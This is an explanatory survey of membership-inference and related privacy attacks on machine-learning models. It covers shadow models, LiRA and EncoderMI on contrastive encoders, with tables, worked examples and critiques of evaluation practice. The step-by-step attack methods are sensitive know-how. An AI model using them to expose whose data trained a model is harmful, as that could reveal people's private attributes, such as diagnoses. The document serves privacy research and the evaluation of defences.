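# Privacy attacks on representation-learning, semi-supervised and language models, compared with attacks on image classifiers

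## How privacy attacks on image classifiers work and what they assume

A privacy attack on a machine-learning model extracts information that the model's owner did not mean to release, usually about the people whose records were used to train it. Many attacks need only black-box access, which means the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers developed the standard attacks between roughly 2016 and 2021, mostly on classifiers, especially image classifiers.

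An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, say 0.97 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and the remainder spread over eight others. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer, and most of the attacks below depend on interpreting this number well. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss in this example is about 0.03. If the classifier had given "cat" a probability of only 0.10, the loss would be 2.3.

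### Leaks about training data and leaks about inputs

A record is a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member otherwise. Five kinds of attack recur in the literature, and they differ in what the attacker starts with.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns | Where the leaked data comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A record, and access to the model | Whether the record was in the training data | Training data |
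| Training-data extraction | Access to a generative model | Records from its training data, which the model outputs | Training data |
| Gradient inversion | The parameter updates that training computed on some records | Those records | Training data |
| Attribute inference | The model's output for a record | A sensitive property of the record | An input to the finished model |
| Embedding inversion | The vector that a model produced for an input | The input | An input to the finished model |

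Membership can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker already holds the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which brought the attack to machine learning, points out that if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

They also explained why leaks about inputs are a separate problem. Suppose a model picks up a correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can then apply the correlation to a stranger, and the owner cannot protect the stranger by leaving their record out, because the record was never in. A model that works on new people at all will permit some inferences about new people. Membership inference has a different character: what it exposes would not be there if the owner had left the record out. (Model inversion,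 the technique behind the well-known reconstructions of faces from classifiers, falls awkwardly between the two, since it typically recovers what is common to a class and not any one training record.)

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, tried to separate the two effects by measuring attribute inference as an attacker's success on training-set members minus its success on the general population. An attack that works equally well on both groups therefore scores zero. They proved that, under this definition, any attribute attack yields an equally strong membership attack, which guesses the attribute and labels the record a member if the guess is right. A broader definition of attribute inference, which suits embeddings better, counts any correct guess about a record, whether or not the record is a member.

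### The trace that training leaves

Membership inference works because models tend to do better on their training records than on new ones. A model overfits when this gap is large. Shokri and colleagues used a commercial Google service to train classifiers on shopping histories, varying only the number of customer types each classifier had to tell apart, and then attacked each one. The attack's precision is the share of records it labelled "member" that were members. Half of the test records were members, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

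| Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

As the gap widens down this table, the output also grows from two numbers to a hundred, and a longer output gives the attacker more information. Overfitting is also not the only factor in leakage. One Amazon-trained model overfitted more than Google's on the same data but leaked less.

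Yeom and colleagues proved the link formally. Their attacker receives a record, drawn by coin flip from either the training data or the population, and must say which. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members). If the loss is at most B, an attacker who answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B has an advantage equal to the generalisation error divided by B. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this attacker labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, and the advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy. Against the 100-class shopping model, that rule would identify 99.9% of members and mislabel 65.9% of non-members, an advantage of 0.34.

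Their practical attack compares the record's loss with the average training loss, which developers often publish, and labels the record a member if its loss is lower. With a single query per record, it reached a precision of 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes.

They also showed that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for a leak. A malicious training program can add secret responses to the model that let anyone with the key identify each member of the training set, while barely changing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

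### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues had used a more laborious method a year earlier. The attacker does not know the target's members, so they train stand-ins, called shadow models, on known data to learn how members and non-members differ. The procedure has four steps.

1. Gather data that resembles the target's training data, and train a number of shadow models on parts of it (Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100), with the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target.
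2. Query each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of other records. Label the outputs "in" and "out".
3. Train an attack network on these labelled outputs, one network per class, to tell "in" from "out".
4. Query the target on the record in question, and give its probabilities, together with the record's true label, to the attack network.

The attacker can use synthetic data for step 1. Against the 100-class shopping model, the attack's precision was 0.935 with real data from the same population and 0.795 when the attacker knew only how often customers bought each product. A third method started from random records and kept the changes that raised the target's confidence. It needed about 156 queries per synthetic record and gave a precision of 0.896, though the attack found only about half of the members. Shokri and colleagues warned that this search might fail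 on high-resolution images, where the space of possible inputs is far larger.

On CIFAR-10, the extra work of training shadow models raised the attack's precision only slightly, from 0.694 with a plain loss threshold to between 0.72 and 0.74. On CIFAR-100, it raised precision from 0.874 to over 0.99. Later papers used simpler attacks. *ML-Leaks* (2018) replaced the set of shadow models with a single one, but still assumed data from the target's distribution. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) mostly used a threshold on the model's confidence, because this performed nearly as well as the trained attack network.

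### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

A single loss threshold ignores that some records are harder to classify than others. A plain picture of a ship gets a low loss from nearly any competent classifier, whether or not it was in the training set, while an odd picture may get a high loss even after the classifier has trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed that, as a result, the loss threshold could confidently identify non-members but not members. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 92% accuracy on new images and ran the attack against it. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its "member" guesses should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its "non-member" guesses were all correct.

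Their remedy was the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which compares a record's score under shadow models trained with it and without it. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the data, so that each record lies in half of the subsets. For one record, every shadow model yields a confidence p, its probability on the correct class. LiRA converts this to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because φ roughly follows a normal curve, whereas p piles up near 0 and 1. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models that had the record and another to the scores from models that did not. Then they query the target once, obtain its score φ, and take the ratio of the two curves' heights at that point:

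$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\ \mu_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\ \mu_{\text{out}},\ \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more true cases at a fixed false-positive rate than a threshold on that ratio. LiRA only approximates this optimal test, since it reduces each model to one score and assumes the scores are normally distributed. An "offline" version uses less compute. It trains shadow models only on data without the record and measures how far the target model's score lies above theirs, so the attacker can finish all the training before choosing whom to attack.

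Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models to compare the attacks. Besides the two image sets, they used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a small GPT-2 language model as the target. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one non-member in a thousand. The second is its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members.

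| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% / 59.4% | 0.0% / 78.0% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| Shadow models with attack network (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% / 59.6% | 1.6% / 74.5% | not tested |
| LiRA | 8.4% / 63.8% | 27.6% / 82.6% | 1.4% / 65.6% |

LiRA improves only modestly on earlier attacks in plain accuracy. By the stricter measure, it improves greatly on images but much less on text. On CIFAR-10, judging each record individually raised the share of members identified from 0% to 1.7%. Converting to φ and using normal curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying shifted and mirrored copies of the image supplied the rest of the gain.

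### A worked example

Suppose that, for one record, the scores are normal with mean 6 if the record was in the training data and mean 4 if it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. (On LiRA's scale a score of 4 means a confidence of 98.2% and a score of 6 means 99.8%. The model is nearly certain either way, and the evidence lies in the last percent or two.) The target returns 5.5. That is half a standard deviation below the member mean and one and a half above the non-member mean, so

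$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.5^2/2}}{e^{-1.5^2/2}} = e^{1} \approx 2.7$$

The score is 2.7 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The probability that the record is a member also depends on the prior, which is the probability of membership before the query. With a prior of 50%, the probability of membership is now 73%. With a prior of 1%, it is only about 2.7%, because odds of 1 to 99 become 2.7 to 99. To reach even odds from a 1% prior, the attacker would need a likelihood ratio of 99. That takes a score of about 7.3, and only about one member in ten scores that high.

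Now suppose 10,000 records follow these two curves, and 100 of them are members. A threshold at 5, midway between the means, flags 84 members and 1,571 non-members. A threshold at 7.09, which flags one non-member in a thousand, flags 14 members and 10 non-members. The stricter threshold misses most members, but its flags are more reliable, although about four in ten are still wrong. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it flags almost no non-members.

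The older summary figure is the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. Here it is 0.92, which sounds excellent but does not show the 1,571 false accusations. Carlini and colleagues made the same point by comparing a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest with one that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. Their preference for reporting results at low false-positive rates has become the convention. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUC as a supplement to those results, and *DIME* (2026), an attack on image generators, adopts the same metrics unchanged because they don't depend on the type of model.

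Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that shadow models usually resemble one another too closely, because researchers train them on overlapping halves of one dataset. The measured variance can then be about half its true value. In the example above, halving both variances would raise the AUC from 0.92 to 0.98 with no change in the real leak. Averages can also hide a much higher risk to individual records. Jälkö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the average true-positive rate was 4%, while the rate for some individual records reached 99.9%, at the same false-positive rate of 0.1%.

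### The 2026 reassessment of LiRA

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested how well the attack works under more realistic conditions. They kept the attacker strong, with 256 shadow models and data from the target's own distribution. But they trained the targets as a careful developer would, with several standard techniques against overfitting and, in some runs, with transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on a large general dataset. They set the attack's threshold from the shadow models alone, whereas earlier evaluations had usually set it on the target's own members and non-members, which a real attacker cannot identify. They also computed precision for priors of 10% and 1%.

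The table below gives the results for CIFAR-10. The loss ratio is the average loss on new images divided by the average loss on training images. The precision columns use a threshold intended to produce one false accusation in 100,000.

| How the target was trained | Accuracy on new images | Loss ratio | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
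| Original LiRA recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| More measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The attack was weaker against more accurate classifiers, so on this evidence the developer gave up no accuracy for the added privacy. The precision figures are averages over very uneven outcomes. At the 1% prior, their standard deviation was 35 percentage points for the middle row and 45 for the bottom one, because a threshold that suits the shadow models often doesn't give the intended result on a particular target. However, LiRA stayed precise against the top row's model, which overfits in its losses, even when only one candidate in a hundred was a member. That model still reached 93.6% accuracy on new images.

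Jebreel and Sánchez then repeated the whole attack twelve times, changing only the random seed. Any two runs agreed on about half of the records that either flagged, and all twelve agreed on 7.6%. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs, so LiRA is more reliable for finding the exposed region of a dataset than for identifying a particular person.

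A companion paper, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), goes further and judges the known attacks on classifiers a weak threat. By its standards, an attack is a genuine threat only if it succeeds against a competitive model that does not overfit, reaches 95% precision at a 10% prior probability of membership, and takes fewer resources than training the target did. It also argues that an attacker can deduce a private attribute beyond doubt only when the training data covers an entire population, in which case membership is not secret.

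An insurer or a blackmailer could act on evidence far short of "beyond doubt", and Jebreel and Sánchez allow that moderate precision may supply targets for further investigation. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, count an attack as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people. The 2026 results undermine the practice of using a high LiRA score on an overfitted test model to estimate the risk of a deployed one, but they do not show that the most exposed records in a well-trained model are safe.

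### Encoders, semi-supervised classifiers and language models

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a vector, called an embedding, for use in tasks such as search or classification. Inputs with similar content should receive nearby embeddings. The individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning and are not probabilities.

Contrastive learning is a common way to train an encoder without labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, called views, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It then adjusts the encoder to move the embeddings of the two views closer together and further from those of other images. Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which creates a training task from the unlabelled data itself.

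Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled and many unlabelled records. Typically, the partly trained model predicts a class for an unlabelled image, and training then treats this prediction, called a pseudo-label, as the true label. The finished model returns class probabilities like any other classifier.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The largest models train on text from much of the public web.

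### Six assumptions

The attacks on classifiers rely on six assumptions. All six hold in a laboratory test on CIFAR-10, which is partly why the assumptions attracted little attention.

1. The output is a set of class probabilities. Shokri and colleagues tested what happens when a model returns only the name of the likeliest class: on shopping records, the accuracy of their attack fell from 0.92 to 0.66. An embedding contains no class name at all.

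2. The attacker knows the true label. LiRA reads the probability on the correct class, and the attack network of Shokri and colleagues takes the label as an input. For an image that nobody ever labelled, there may be no such thing to know. In semi-supervised learning, the model may have trained on a pseudo-label that differs from the truth.

3. Each record has its own loss. A classifier's loss on a photograph depends on that photograph, its label and the model. A contrastive loss also depends on which other images happened to share the batch, so no single number belongs to the record.

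4. Shadow models are affordable. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model, so 256 of them take about 26 hours one after another. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, note that for large modern models even one extra training run can cost too much. Their substitute trains nothing: it queries the target on images similar to the record and uses those scores in place of the missing shadow models' scores. They tested it on small image classifiers.

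5. The test's members and non-members come from one distribution. Yeom and colleagues drew both from the same population so that only access to the model could help the attacker. With a deployed model, outsiders rarely know which records are members, and they may have to assemble the two groups from different sources. If the members are older documents and the non-members newer ones, an "attack" can succeed by telling dates apart without consulting the model. Such a difference, which has nothing to do with training, is a distribution shift.

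6. The attacker already holds the whole record. Without every pixel of the image there is no loss to compute, and with every pixel the attack yields a single yes or no. Someone who knows only part of a medical file, or the first line of a letter, cannot run any of the membership attacks described above. That person needs an attack that supplies the missing part.

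## Membership inference on contrastive image encoders

A contrastive encoder breaks the first three of these assumptions because the attacker has no class probabilities, no true labels and no separate loss for each image. Two groups attacked such encoders in 2021. One turned the encoder into a classifier and ran the existing attacks on it. The other looked in the embeddings for a new sign that an image had been used in training.

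### The contrastive loss

Training goes through the images in batches. SimCLR, one of the standard contrastive methods, makes two views of each of the N images in a batch, so the encoder processes 2N views at a time. If views i and j come from the same image, and z_i and z_j are their vectors, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

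The function sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum runs over all other views in the batch, including the partner view j.

The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner for view i from the 2N − 1 candidates. The loss is therefore cross-entropy again, with the other view of the same picture as the correct class. Nobody has to label the correct class, because the training program made both views.

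An image's loss depends on the other images in its batch. For example, take a batch of three images and set τ to 0.5. Suppose the first image's two views have a similarity of 0.9, and the first view has a similarity of 0.1 with each of the four views of the other images. The loss is −log(e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + 4e^0.2)), or about 0.59. If we replace one of the other images with a lookalike whose two views each have a similarity of 0.7 with that first view, the loss rises to 1.01, although neither the first image nor the encoder has changed.

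*Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this dependence. Differentially private training limits how far any one record can change the model by capping each record's gradient (the parameter change computed from its loss term) at a size C and adding noise in proportion to the most that one record could contribute. In a classifier, adding a record to a batch changes the summed gradient by at most C. In a contrastive encoder, the new record enters the denominator of all B loss terms already in the batch and adds a term of its own, so the bound grows to (2B + 1)C, or 4,097C for a batch of 2,048 pairs.

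Most of the experiments below use MoCo (momentum contrast), which keeps a queue of vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produced from earlier batches. MoCo compares each view of an image with the other view of the same image and with every vector in the queue. An outsider cannot know what was in the queue when a given image came up in training.

SimCLR passes each embedding through a small extra network, the projection head, before computing the loss, and developers discard this network after training. Someone who queries the finished encoder therefore cannot compute the training loss, even on a batch they chose themselves.

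### Attacking through an added classifier

A contrastive encoder does not output class probabilities, so He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, added a single classification layer that does. They trained a SimCLR encoder on the target's images without labels, froze it, and trained the added layer on the same images with their labels. They could then use a shadow model and an attack network much as Shokri and colleagues had. The attack network took as input the two largest probabilities and a flag for whether the prediction was right.

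On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack was right 62.0% of the time on the contrastive encoder and 81.0% of the time on an ordinary classifier with the same architecture (ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network). On CIFAR-100, with a smaller network called MobileNetV2, the figures were 62.5% and 93.1%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in each case.

He and Zhang attributed the difference to overfitting. The encoder trains on randomly cropped and recoloured views that often look quite unlike the original image, so in their account it memorises less of the original. Their CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, with a gap between training and test accuracy of 24.9 percentage points for the contrastive model and 67.8 for the ordinary one. The simple rule from Yeom and colleagues, which labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, would be right 62.5%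 of the time on the contrastive model. The trained attack achieved the same accuracy, so it seems to have gained nothing from the model's probabilities beyond whether the prediction was right. On the ordinary classifier, the rule would be right 83.9% of the time, and the trained attack did about nine points better.

The comparison was not on equal terms, however. He and Zhang first trained every contrastive encoder for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on STL-10's unlabelled images, while the ordinary classifiers started from scratch. On STL-10 with ResNet-18, the 18-layer version, the contrastive model classified 72.6% of new images correctly and its rival only 53.8%. Some of the extra privacy may come from the additional data, or from freezing everything except one layer. The experiment also cannot separate what the encoder leaked from what the added layer leaked, since both had trained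 on the members. (The same paper found that contrastive encoders were more exposed than classifiers to attribute inference.)

### Five adapted attacks

*EncoderMI* (Liu and Qu, 2021) attacked the encoder without relying on a classifier trained on its members. The main target was a ResNet-18 trained with the first version of MoCo on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 1,600 epochs. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images served as non-members. Before presenting its own method, the paper adapted five existing attacks and tested them under conditions that favored the attacker, who had a shadow encoder with the target's architecture and training method, and data from the same source.

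| Baseline | What the attacker examines | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The class probabilities from a classifier built on the encoder | 55.1% |
| B | Whether that classifier correctly labels the image and ten altered copies | 54.6% |
| C | The classifier's probabilities for ten copies, each altered slightly to push it towards a different class | 52.8% |
| D | The embedding, treated as if it were a list of class probabilities | 50.7% |
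| E | The similarity between the embedding of the image's central patch and those of the eight patches around it | 64.5% |

The figure for B is doubtful. Liu and Qu also report a precision of 63.1% and a recall (the share of members it found) of 58.2%, which would mean an accuracy of about 62% on an even mix of members and non-members. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. B also needs the true label of each image, which an attacker would rarely have for unlabelled training data.

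A, B and C share a weakness. Unlike He and Zhang's added layer, the classifier here was trained on 10,000 other images, so it had seen neither the encoder's members nor its non-members. Any evidence of membership therefore had to come from the encoder and still be detectable in the classifier's ten class probabilities.

D failed for a different reason. Liu and Qu argue that a single embedding does not reveal overfitting, since it has no correct answer to be compared with, as a classifier's output does. D probably also failed because its attack network was trained on the shadow encoder's embeddings and then applied to the target's. The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. Two encoders trained separately can therefore hold the same information in different coordinates, and what the network learned about the 17th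 number in one encoder's embeddings may not apply to the 17th number in the other's.

E, which Liu and Qu borrowed from an attack on text embeddings, was the exception. It compares embeddings from the same encoder with each other, so the choice of coordinates does not affect the comparison. Patches of an image also resemble the cropped views used in training.

### EncoderMI

EncoderMI compares views of the same image, as contrastive training does. MoCo makes about 3,200 views of each training image over 1,600 epochs, and an overfitted encoder matches views of those images better than views of new ones. The attack has four steps.

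1. Gather 20,000 images and split them in half. Train a shadow encoder on one half, so that its members and non-members are known.
2. Make ten views of each of the 20,000 images, and obtain the shadow encoder's embedding for each view. Ten embeddings form 45 pairs. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. Sort each image's 45 similarities from largest to smallest, label them "member" or "non-member", and train a small neural network, the inference classifier, to tell the two apart.
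4. Make ten views of the image in question, query the target encoder with them, compute the 45 similarities and give them to the inference classifier.

A simpler version replaces the inference classifier with a threshold on the average similarity. Suppose four of the shadow encoder's members have average similarities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.86, and four non-members have 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.91 classifies seven of the eight correctly, and no other threshold does better.

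A simpler example uses three views of a new image instead of ten, and a target that returns embeddings with only two numbers each, so that each embedding is an arrow on a page. If the arrows point at 0°, 10° and 20°, the three pairwise cosines are 0.985, 0.985 and 0.940, which average 0.97, and the attack labels the image a member. If the arrows point at 0°, 25° and 50°, the cosines are 0.906, 0.906 and 0.643, which average 0.82, and the attack labels the image a non-member.

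EncoderMI would probably classify a photograph of a clear blue sky as a training image even if it were not one, because every crop of it looks alike and would receive a similar embedding. EncoderMI uses only one shadow encoder, so it cannot correct for such easy images the way LiRA does.

The attack still worked far better than the baselines. The table gives its accuracy both when the attacker knows the training data's distribution, the encoder's architecture and the training method, and when the attacker knows none of these and has to build the shadow encoder on wrong assumptions.

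| Target's training images | All three known | None known |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| STL-10 | 90.1% | 81.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 96.5% | 88.7% |

The threshold on average similarity reached 86.6% against the CIFAR-10 encoder when all three were known, so most of the signal lies in one number per image. The STL-10 row needs some caution because its members came from the set's unlabelled images and its non-members from the labelled ones, and He and Zhang describe the unlabelled images as coming from a broader distribution. In the CIFAR-10 test, both groups came from one collection.

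Liu and Qu also tracked the average similarity during training. It rose for members and fell for non-members, which supports their view that the attack detects overfitting. Stopping training early made the attack less accurate but also made the encoder less useful for classification. In a separate test, the attack lost accuracy as the training set grew. Liu and Qu also tried the attack on CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, whose training images are unknown.

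The attack's 91.4% accuracy overstates the threat when members are rare. Its precision of 90.1% and recall of 93.5% imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of non-members. Among 10,000 images of which 100 are members, it would flag about 94 members and just over 1,000 non-members, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. Reporting results at a low false-positive rate was not yet standard, and Liu and Qu did not do so.

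### The 2025 re-evaluation

*When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested EncoderMI again on three versions of MoCo. Version 2 alters images more strongly to make its views, and during training it puts a two-layer network after the encoder where version 1 has a single layer. Version 3 adds more layers and drops the queue, instead comparing each view with the other images in its batch. The usefulness column below gives the accuracy of a simple method that classifies a new image by finding the training images with the most similar embeddings. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

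The attack on raw embeddings trains a small neural network on the encoder's output, the same approach that failed earlier as baseline D. The anchor attack measures how far an image's embedding is from those of 2,000 reference images. It comes from research on encoders that recognise the same person in different photographs. All results are for CIFAR-100.

| Encoder | Usefulness | EncoderMI | Anchor attack | Raw embeddings |
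|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MoCo v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 65.8% | 78.8% |

Sun and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between an encoder's privacy and its usefulness. The overall trend supports this, since version 3 leaked the most and version 1 hardly at all, but the increases in leakage did not closely match the increases in usefulness. For ResNet-18, moving from version 2 to version 3 raised EncoderMI's accuracy by more than 15 points while usefulness stayed level. For ViT-Small, moving from version 1 to version 2 made the encoder much more useful, but every attack stayed at chance. He and Zhang had found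 that contrastive models were harder to attack than ordinary classifiers and, on most datasets, more accurate. Version 3 may leak because of how it is trained rather than because of the quality of its features.

The paper also reports the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. These values must be percentages, because the column reaches 5.858 and a fraction cannot exceed 1. Attacks at chance also have entries of about 0.1, which matches the 0.1% of members that guessing should catch. The values for the ResNet-18 encoder trained with version 3 are therefore about 0.3%, not 30%.

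Even in the right unit, these figures add no information beyond precision. In the CIFAR-100 results above, every entry equals 0.1 × precision / (1 − precision), to within rounding. On an even mix of members and non-members, precision / (1 − precision) is the ratio of true positives to false positives at the attack's ordinary threshold. The figures are therefore valid only if that ratio stays the same at a much stricter threshold, which is what a test at a low false-positive rate should measure. How many members these attacks could identify with confidence is still unknown.

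### Why the two experiments disagree

In the 2021 experiment, EncoderMI was highly accurate against MoCo v1 and raw embeddings were useless. In the 2025 experiment, EncoderMI failed completely against MoCo v1, and raw embeddings worked as well as any other method against MoCo v3. The two experiments' set-ups differed in several ways.

| | Liu and Qu | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images the target trained on | 10,000 | 20,000 |
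| Training epochs | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Real members held by the attacker | None | 2,000 |
| Shadow encoder | One, trained on 10,000 other images | None |
| Examples for training the attack | 10,000 shadow members and 10,000 shadow non-members | 2,000 real members and 2,000 real non-members |
| EncoderMI on MoCo v1, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% (ResNet-18) | 49.4% (ResNet-50) |
| Raw embeddings on MoCo v1, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% (ResNet-18) | 49.7% (ResNet-50) |

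The last row shows that the papers' results for raw embeddings agree where their targets are most alike. Sun and colleagues got better results from raw embeddings only on versions 2 and 3, which Liu and Qu did not attack. Sun and colleagues also trained the attack network on the target's own embeddings of images known to be members, so mismatched coordinates were not a problem. Neither paper trains a raw-embedding attack on a shadow encoder and then uses it against version 3, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer training method and how much from the known members.

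Liu and Qu's statement that an embedding does not capture overfitting was too broad, because an embedding can reveal membership, at least to an attacker who already holds a tenth of the training set. Such an attacker could be a hospital in Liu and Qu's own example, where a group of hospitals pool their scans to train an encoder. Each hospital knows its own contribution and might want to learn about the others'. An attacker who holds none of the training set would still need a signal that carries over from a shadow encoder.

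The collapse of EncoderMI on version 1 is harder to explain. Liu and Qu's test suggests that doubling the training set should weaken the attack, but a fall from 91% to chance seems too large for that alone, and longer training should have strengthened the attack. Having fewer examples to train the attack does not explain the fall either, because the same number was enough to reach 96.0% on version 3 with the same data and architecture.

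Another candidate is MoCo's queue, which holds 65,536 vectors by default, and Liu and Qu say they kept the default settings. With only 10,000 training images, such a queue would hold six or seven old vectors for every image, so training would push each view away from earlier versions of its own image. Sun and colleagues largely avoided this by shortening the queue to 16,384, below the size of their training set. It is still unknown whether this affects what the encoder leaks, though one more training run could help settle the question. Until then, the 91.4% is better treated as a result about one training recipe than about contrastive encoders in general.

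### Attacking through the length of the embedding

The length of a raw embedding, the square root of the sum of its squared values, might indicate membership. Sun and colleagues measured this length as a ResNet-50 was trained with MoCo v2. As training continued, non-members came to have longer embeddings than members on average.

The attack based on this difference needs no neural network. The attacker queries the encoder once for each of a set of known members and non-members, computes the lengths of the vectors it returns, and fits a normal curve to each group's lengths. For a new image, the attacker computes the length and answers "member" if the members' curve is higher at that point. The paper suggests that images made of random pixels could replace the non-members, but a curve fitted to noise may not describe photographs. The paper's comparison of the attacks' requirements lists 2,000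 real non-members.

The final step computes LiRA's likelihood ratio, but with one pair of distributions for all images instead of a separate pair for each image. An image whose content gives it a short embedding will therefore look like a member even if it was not in the training set.

Against ResNet-50 encoders trained on CIFAR-100, the length attack scored 49.6% on version 1, 76.5% on version 2 and 96.8% on version 3. EncoderMI scored 51.2%, 62.7% and 94.6% on the same encoders. The length attack also lost the least accuracy when Sun and colleagues reduced the number of known members or limited the number of queries. EncoderMI needs ten queries per image.

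*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) explains how a vector's length can reveal something about the training data even though the loss does not depend on it. Changing a vector's length does not alter its cosine with any other vector, so the gradient of the loss is always at right angles to the vector. A step of length s in that direction increases the vector's length from r to √(r² + s²), so a vector of length 10 grows to about 10.05 after a step of length 1. Kinds of image that appear often in training receive more such steps and should end up with longer vectors. In a real network, this growth is only a tendency, because all the images share the same parameters and training usually includes a penalty that shrinks those parameters.

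This predicts the opposite of what Sun and colleagues observed. Draganov and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and with SimSiam, a related method that doesn't use dissimilar images, and found that unseen test images had slightly shorter embeddings than training images. The conflict may arise because the mechanism applies to the vector that enters the loss, whereas Sun and colleagues measured the encoder's output, which passes through further layers first. The argument doesn't determine how length behaves at that earlier stage. The two studies also used different training methods.

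The results of Draganov and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the 2025 tests. Sun and colleagues tried the length attack on the official MoCo encoders, which were trained on ImageNet, and it reached 68.8% on version 2 and 60.9% on version 3. But the members were ImageNet photographs and the non-members were CIFAR-100 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the test included a distribution shift. When Draganov and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, the embeddings of CIFAR-100 images were much shorter than those of the training images, while those of unseen CIFAR-10 images were only slightly shorter. Because embedding length depends more on an image's source than on its membership, the test on the official encoders may have detected only the difference between the two datasets.

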